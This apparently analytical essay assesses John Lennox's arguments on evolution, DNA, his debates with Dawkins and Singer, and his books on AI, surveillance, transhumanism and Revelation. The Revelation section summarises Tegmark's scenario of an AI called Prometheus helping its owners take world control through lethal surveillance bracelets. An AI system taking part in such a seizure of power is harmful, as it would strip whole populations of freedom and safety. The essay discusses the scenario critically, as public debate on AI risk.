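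Plantinga answers that natural selection favours useful behaviour, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. Someone who takes every rustle in the grass for a snake will usually be wrong, but may live longer than a neighbour who is usually right. Correct opinions about quantum physics or the existence of God gave our ancestors no such advantage. This is a fair point, and one reason scientists rely on instruments, mathematics and repeated experiments rather than intuition alone. It justifies caution about very abstract conclusions, including theological ones, but falls well short of showing that an atheist cannot trust reason at all.

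Lennox's argument about Ford also counts against this one. If a full account of how an engine runs leaves room for Ford's purposes, then a full account of the atoms in a brain leaves room for reasons. A mathematician may accept a proof both because certain neurons fired and because the proof is valid. Lennox is arguing against strict reductionists, who say that thoughts are nothing but chemistry, and his argument has some force against their view, but many atheists do not hold it.

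### DNA and information

*God's Undertaker* and its successor, *Cosmic Chemistry* (2021), make a more positive case for a creator, based on the information in DNA. In the Alabama debate, Lennox cited the neuroscientist Roger Sperry for the idea that the chemistry of paper and ink does not explain the message on the page. Lennox said that DNA also carries a message, and that a mind is the best explanation for it. He made the same case years later in the Hoover Institution's *Meyer, Lennox, and Tour*, where he called this "a word based universe".

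In *God's Undertaker*, Lennox also makes a mathematical version of the argument, using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million repetitions of "AB" contain little information because a very short program can print them, while a typical random string of the same length contains a great deal because no program much shorter than the string can print it. A program that follows fixed rules cannot print a string with much more information than the program and its input already contain. Lennox concludes that the laws of nature, working on simple chemicals, could not have produced the genome.

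The mathematics is correct, but evolution is not a program with fixed rules and a fixed input, because random mutations keep adding information in this technical sense. Most of it is useless, and natural selection removes what does harm and spreads what helps. For example, a distant ancestor of humans and apes had a single gene for the eye pigment that responds to red and green light. A copying error duplicated the gene, mutations made the two copies different, and the ancestor's descendants could tell red from green. The genome had gained useful information without anyone writing it. Dawkins summarized this reply by calling natural selection "the very opposite of chance".

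Lennox has a stronger case on the origin of life. Natural selection needs something that already copies itself, and he pointed out in Alabama that evolution assumes such a thing and does not explain it. Dawkins overstated the science when he said that scientists now understand "essentially how life came into being", because how the first self-copying molecules formed is still unknown. That gap is not evidence of a designer, however, and Lennox himself calls it lazy to say that God did whatever science cannot yet explain. He argues that some gaps close as science advances while others widen. He would count this one among those that widen, but nobody can be sure until the research is done.

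### Singer in Melbourne

Peter Singer, the Australian moral philosopher, is known for defending animals and for arguing that parents may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Christians wrote to Lennox before the debate, urging him to attack Singer fiercely. Lennox instead began by recommending Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*, which argues that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor.

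The debate is best known for a short exchange, which Lennox retold in the CBC interview. He had told the audience that his parents were Christians. Singer said his biggest objection to religion was that people stay in the faith they were brought up in. Lennox asked whether Singer's parents had been atheists, and Singer said they had. "So you've remained in the faith of your upbringing," Lennox said. Singer objected that atheism is not a faith. "Oh, sorry, Peter," Lennox replied. "I thought you believed it."

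The retort is a good one against Singer himself. The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, and if growing up with a belief were enough to discredit it, Singer's atheism would be discredited along with Lennox's Christianity.

But Dawkins had given a stronger form of the objection in his opening statement in Alabama. At about nine he realised that if he had been born in Afghanistan or India he would have had a different religion. Children in Riyadh mostly grow up Muslim and children in Lima mostly Catholic, and the two religions disagree on whether Jesus was the son of God, so at least one group is wrong about something central to its faith. That makes upbringing a poor guide to religious truth, even if Singer also took after his parents. The retort would not have worked on Dawkins, who was brought up Christian and left the faith.

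The joke about faith depends on two meanings of the word. Lennox uses it for any belief or trust, which may rest on good evidence or bad, while Singer and Dawkins use it for belief that goes beyond the evidence. In Lennox's sense atheism is a faith, but so is belief in gravity, and calling atheism a faith does not show that it is as well or as badly supported as Christianity. When Lennox used the same line on Dawkins four years earlier, Dawkins replied that Lennox was an atheist about Zeus and would hardly call that his faith. Lennox said that Zeus was irrelevant, because he and Dawkins were offering rival explanations of the whole universe. This is a better argument than the joke, because someone who claims that the universe is all there is must give reasons, just as a Christian must, although an atheist who merely finds the case for God unconvincing claims less and has less to defend.

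The account of Singer's opinion of the evening comes only from Lennox, who says Singer thanked him afterwards, told him no Christian had ever treated him like this, and invited him to a lecture the next night.

Lennox told Brierley in 2026 that confrontational debates "were okay for a time" but required too much time, organisation and preparation. He now prefers a moderated discussion, in which two people set out their views side by side and leave the audience to decide.

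## How Lennox came to write about artificial intelligence, and what he argues

Lennox was 76 when he published *2084: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* in 2020. He followed it with a much longer second edition, *2084 and the AI Revolution* (2024), and with *God, AI and the End of History* (2025), a commentary on the Book of Revelation. All three are for general readers and present Christianity as the answer to the hopes people place in technology.

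### The route to *2084*

Lennox told Eternity News that his interest in artificial intelligence came from two books by C. S. Lewis. *The Abolition of Man* (1943) warns that people who gain the power to remake human nature will use it to rule everyone else. In the novel *That Hideous Strength* (1945), scientists preserve a human brain to increase their own power. Both books deal with questions that Lennox later studied for his bioethics degree.

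The book began when the organisers of a London conference for Christian leaders asked him to speak about AI. He refused, telling them they had "the wrong person", as he recalled in an interview for The Master's University. They explained that they wanted a talk on what the Bible says a human being is, in the light of AI. He accepted, began reading about the technology, and continued for several years.

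Lennox drew much of his material from two popular authors. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *Homo Deus* about humans using technology to become something like gods. In Dan Brown's thriller *Origin*, a technologist claims that science can show where we come from and where we are going, and Lennox took up the same two questions in *2084*. When Eternity News asked whether a Dan Brown novel was an easy target, he said he was interested in what influences millions of people. He also complained, fairly, that Brown's technologist bases his claim on the work of a real physicist, Jeremy England, who has said that the novel contains no real science to argue over, as Costi points out in *How should Christians respond to Artificial Intelligence?*

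The Oxford chemist Peter Atkins, an atheist, suggested the title of Lennox's book on artificial intelligence, *2084*, after Orwell's *1984*. The two were travelling to a debate and had agreed not to discuss it in the car, so they talked about what they were writing instead. Lennox credits Atkins in the preface.

Lennox also says at the start of the book that he is not an AI expert. He argues that people don't need to know how to build an autonomous weapon to have an informed view on the ethics of using one. A commenter on Costi's review replied that an author who does not know how a technology works may end up discussing the ethics of things that cannot happen. Lennox is right about weapons and cameras, whose effects anyone can see. But he also predicts what machines will never be able to do, and technical knowledge matters a good deal for such predictions.

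### Narrow AI, AGI and transhumanism

Narrow AI is Lennox's term for a system that does one task that normally requires human intelligence. His usual example is a program that diagnoses lung disease by comparing a patient's X-ray with a million others that specialists have labelled by disease. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to take humans beyond their present limits, including death.

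Lennox sometimes conflates AGI with transhumanism. In an interview with Bible Gateway, he counted attempts to enhance living people with drugs and biotechnology as a form of AGI, alongside attempts to build a superintelligent machine. Most AI researchers use the term only for machines. The difference matters because Lennox's doubts about copying a human mind onto silicon are no reason to doubt that engineers can build a very capable machine.

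Large language models such as ChatGPT also fit badly into his scheme, because one model can do many tasks. Lennox himself gave an example in a February 2026 webinar, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He had asked ChatGPT for a film scene to illustrate a saying of Jesus about walking in daylight. In about thirty seconds it produced one that he called "absolutely brilliant", and then offered camera directions.

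### Does a machine need to be conscious?

Lennox describes AI as simulated intelligence, by which he means that a machine produces output that normally requires intelligence but understands nothing. According to Christian Today, he told Steven Bartlett in June 2026 that machines do not understand "the redness of red", the kind of experience philosophers call qualia.

He also predicts that machines are unlikely to surpass humans in every respect, a likelihood he called "very slim" in the Mind Matters interview *Why Oxford's John Lennox Wrote a Book on AI Promises and Threats*. He argues that human intelligence is bound up with consciousness, that no scientist knows what consciousness is, and that people cannot build what they do not understand.

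The prediction does not follow. Humans may be both intelligent and conscious without needing consciousness for every intelligent task. Chess programs beat the best human players, though few people think they experience anything. People can also make things they do not understand. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. Engineers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, and they often cannot explain how the model arrives at an answer. Lennox said much the same in the February webinar, describing leading scientists as scared of systems they cannot control or understand. He also likes to quote Stephen Hawking's remark that the real risk with AI is competence, not malice, and a machine can be competent without being conscious.

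In *2084*, Lennox makes the stronger claim that humans will never make a conscious machine. But if nobody knows what consciousness is, nobody can rule out that a machine could have it. He compares language models to predictive texting, which fairly describes how they produce words. By his own argument about levels of explanation, though, describing the mechanism does not settle whether anything more is going on.

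He also cited the Oxford physicist Roger Penrose in a 2025 discussion with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Penrose starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. He argues that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, which no computer following those rules can do. The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and the rules can prove that too. To know that the statement itself is true, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent, which perhaps nobody knows when the rules are complicated. Lennox acknowledged that the argument is "highly controversial".

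Vervaeke agreed with Lennox that present machines are not conscious, but doubted their intelligence for another reason. He thinks intelligence is mainly the ability to ignore nearly all the available information and pick out what is relevant. Language models get this ability from the people who wrote their training data and rated their answers, so he called them "parasitic zombies". He added that they could still be very dangerous.

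### A test from group theory

A good test came from Lennox's own subject in October 2026, when the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A simple group is one whose only normal subgroups are the identity and the whole group, such as the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. A finite group is soluble if all its pieces are cyclic groups with a prime number of elements. The classification lists every finite simple group: the cyclic ones, the groups of even rearrangements of five or more objects, sixteen other infinite families, and 26 exceptions.

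About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues make clear in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom gave the agents a plan of the human proof to work from.

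The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. The most serious was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a claim in that proof fails for the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. Axiom and the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon closed the gap with a new theorem.

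This refutes some of what Lennox said in 2020. A passage in *2084* describes the general ability to reason about things that exist only in our minds as "fundamentally lacking in AI systems". A group with 58,800 elements is such a thing, and a system that proves theorems about it is reasoning about it in any sense that matters to mathematics. In Mind Matters' *Exclusive!: John Lennox Answers Our Questions About AI in 2084*, Lennox also agreed with the suggestion that the intelligence in an AI system is really its programmer's. That is hard to maintain when the agents found an error that had been in print for forty years and that no programmer had told them to find.

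The result does not show that the agents were conscious or found the mathematics beautiful, and Lennox can still say that they understood nothing. But a simulated proof is a real proof if every step is valid, whereas a simulated storm produces no rain. If the agents understood nothing, then research mathematics does not require understanding in his sense, and his main reason for thinking superintelligence unlikely is much weaker.

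Lennox has become somewhat less sceptical about what AI can do. In July 2025 he still thought that AGI was a very long way off. By the following February, after reading a software developer's account of a system that wrote and tested a complete app, he was saying that AI showed signs of agency "in a very restricted but real sense". He also pointed out that scientists had tried for fifty years to predict the structure of proteins before an AI system did it, so things that people call impossible may later turn out to be possible.

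### Surveillance

Lennox told Mind Matters in 2020 that control by powerful people was a "much greater danger" than machines outsmarting humans, because it needs only narrow AI, which already exists. Police can use facial recognition to find a terrorist in a football crowd, but the Chinese government has also used it to watch and control the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Some systems can recognise people from behind by the way they walk. Lennox often adds that Western countries already have all the necessary equipment and differ only in that no central government controls it yet.

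Lennox also worries about voluntary surveillance. He says he likes his smartphone, but that it is a tracker he chooses to carry. Orwell imagined a state that watches people by force, and Aldous Huxley imagined one that keeps them content. Lennox suspects that both are happening at once.

His warning about surveillance is the strongest part of his case. It doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness or on religious belief, and the evidence from Xinjiang is extensive. He is less reliable on China's social credit system, which he describes as giving citizens points that rise and fall with their behaviour. Some cities have tried schemes like that, but China has no single national score, and the national system consists largely of blacklists and records of whether people and companies obey the law and pay their debts. Lennox does say that the system is complex and only partly in operation. The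 danger from surveillance also doesn't reduce the danger from more capable machines, which a government could use as well.

### Transhumanism and the resurrection

Lennox says Harari sets two aims for the twenty-first century: to solve death as a technical problem, and to make people much happier through drugs, implants and genetic changes. Lennox replies that the transhumanists are "too late", because God overcame death when he raised Jesus, and that everyone who trusts in Christ will rise too. He also thinks they offer "too little", because better bodies and faster brains would not remove human evil. Transhumanists want humans to become gods, whereas Christians believe that God became human, and Lennox told Eternity News that this contrast convinced him the book was worth writing.

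The argument will persuade only people who already believe in the resurrection or whom Lennox can convince of it by other means. To anyone else, it compares one unproven hope with another. Lennox also expects too much of medicine. A drug that slowed ageing would not make anyone kinder, but vaccines don't either, and he does not object to them.

Lennox has a better argument about altering the human germ line, the DNA that people pass on to their descendants. Glasses help one person, he says, but a change to the germ line would give every later generation a specification chosen by a few scientists, and might be impossible to reverse. This argument does not depend on belief in God. He also cites Nazi eugenics and the Soviet attempt to create a "New Man" as earlier projects to perfect humanity. These examples are a good warning about governments that impose such a programme, but a weaker one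 about adults who choose a treatment for themselves.

Harari is in one respect an odd opponent, because he presented *Homo Deus* as a discussion of where humanity may be heading and has become one of the best-known critics of AI. Gollmer's very favourable *Review of John C. Lennox’s Book 2084 and the AI Revolution* (2026) describes the second edition as mainly a counterpoint to Harari.

### Revelation 13

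The thirteenth chapter of Revelation describes two beasts. The second gives breath to an image of the first, so that the image can speak and cause the death of anyone who refuses to worship it. Everyone must also take a mark on the right hand or forehead, and nobody can buy or sell without it.

Lennox compares this with a scenario in *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, in which an AI called Prometheus makes its owners rich and eventually allows them to control the world. Every citizen could then be forced to wear a security bracelet that records their speech and movements and can inject a lethal toxin if they disobey. Lennox argues that if serious people consider this possible, they should also take seriously a similar prediction from the first century. According to Evangelicals Now, he asked in The Times whether the biblical image could be "a diabolical AI system".

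Many scholars think the passage is about the Roman Empire of its author's day. The cities of Asia Minor, where the book's first readers lived, had temples and statues for the worship of emperors, and ancient priests sometimes made statues appear to speak. The chapter also gives the beast a number, 666. Hebrew letters double as numerals, and "Nero Caesar" in Hebrew letters adds up to 50 + 200 + 6 + 50 + 100 + 60 + 200, which is 666. If the name follows the Latin "Nero" instead of the Greek "Neron", it loses the second 50 and the total is 616, the number in some early manuscripts.

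Lennox accepts that the Book of Revelation had meaning for Christians under Roman rule, but he thinks a prophecy can have both an early and a later fulfilment. He relies on 2 Thessalonians, where Paul says that a "man of lawlessness" will claim to be God before Christ returns, and that this lawlessness is already at work. Lennox concludes that emperor worship was an early case of something that will reach its climax in the future.

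Someone who already believes in biblical prophecy can reasonably read the chapter this way. But this reading gives nobody else a reason to believe in prophecy, because any later tyranny could count as another fulfilment. The resemblance to Tegmark is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who imagines total control will think of watching people, controlling their livelihoods and killing those who resist. Tegmark's scenario is worth considering because of his reasoning about technology, which doesn't support Revelation.

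Lennox is usually careful here. He told Vervaeke, "I'm not saying this is that", and warned against being dogmatic about details. In the February webinar he first said that Tegmark's scenario was "exactly what Revelation is talking about", and then softened this, calling it a reasonable suggestion. Vervaeke was agnostic about the prediction but thought the symbols could help people notice patterns in their own time. Vervaeke had grown up afraid of Revelation. At ten he came home to an empty house and thought God had taken everyone else to heaven. Lennox said the same had happened to him at that age, and that he had told the dog they were the only two left.

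### The later books and the interviews of 2026

The second edition of *2084* is about twice as long as the first, and Lennox still calls it his most recent book on AI. *God, AI and the End of History* is mainly about Revelation. His publishers liked the passages on technology and wanted AI in the title. He says the title has confused many people.

His interview with Bartlett reached far beyond his usual audience, with two million viewers in little more than a week, according to ACL's *John Lennox interviewed on The Diary of a CEO with Steven Bartlett* (2026). In the interview, he warned of a "colossal power grab". He said the people who build AI agree that it needs ethical control, but insist on continuing the research to make it safe. His suspicion is reasonable because, even if some of them sincerely believe that they can make AI safe only by building it, they have a great deal of money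 and power at stake in the question.

He is sometimes careless with other people's forecasts. In the February webinar he said Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI might take half of all white-collar jobs within two years. Amodei had warned that it might take half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

In September 2026, at a Christian conference in the United States, Lennox blamed language models for a rapid decline in reading among the young. Klett reports in *AI could become a ‘very dangerous master’, warns John Lennox* that he fears people who stop reading will stop reading the Bible, and so fall into "spiritual starvation". Surveys in Britain and America had found young people reading less for years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, though chatbots may well be making the decline worse.

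Lennox told the conference that serious believers should work in AI research and bring their ethical principles to it, and he praised the use of AI in translating the Bible. His favourite example of such a researcher is Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has worked on a wearable device that detects seizures. He often compares AI to a sharp knife, which a surgeon and a murderer can both use. The comparison suits an X-ray program better than the agents he described in February, because those agents choose their own way to reach a goal.

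### "Lennox Logic"

Lennox has also experienced the misuse of AI first-hand. In 2026 a missionary asked to publish one of his talks as a booklet, but Lennox had never heard of the talk. He told CBC that he traced it to "Lennox Logic", a site where a deepfake of him delivered AI-written talks. They included political remarks about the Middle East that he says he would never have made.

Lennox says the site had attracted over seven thousand followers. He thought the imitation was clumsy, but it fooled the missionary, who had a strong theological background, and at least one other person who wrote to him. Google took it down, which suggests it was a YouTube channel. Two more appeared almost immediately, and Google removed those too.

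### Reviews and policy

Most of the reviews are by Christians, and most are favourable. The Gospel Coalition praised the first edition for engaging with secular thinkers, but wished Lennox had said more about particular moral problems such as work, privacy and weapons. Nathan Barczi, a pastor with a doctorate from MIT, recommended the second edition in the Center for Pastor Theologians' *2084 and the AI Revolution* (2025), but noted that it leaves out the energy AI uses.

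Barczi also found a weakness in Lennox's defence of human uniqueness. If humans are special because of what their minds can do, better machines may match them. He wanted a fuller account of what it means to bear God's image. Lennox has an answer in his talks, where he says that humans are special because God became human. No advance in AI could affect that claim, but only a Christian will accept it.

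Some of his audience take the link with prophecy further than he does. Endtime Ministries' *Oxford Scholar Warns of AI’s Spiritual and Societal Risks* presents his warnings about surveillance and totalitarian control as prophecy news.

Lennox does not appear to have backed any specific AI policy, such as a licensing law, a treaty or a pause in development. He has said since 2020 that technology is advancing faster than ethics, and he wants developers to build ethical rules into their systems, but he has not said who should write or enforce those rules. The closest he has come is welcoming moves in some countries to ban smartphones for children under 16. Australia, which acted first, bans social media accounts for under-16s, not the phones themselves.
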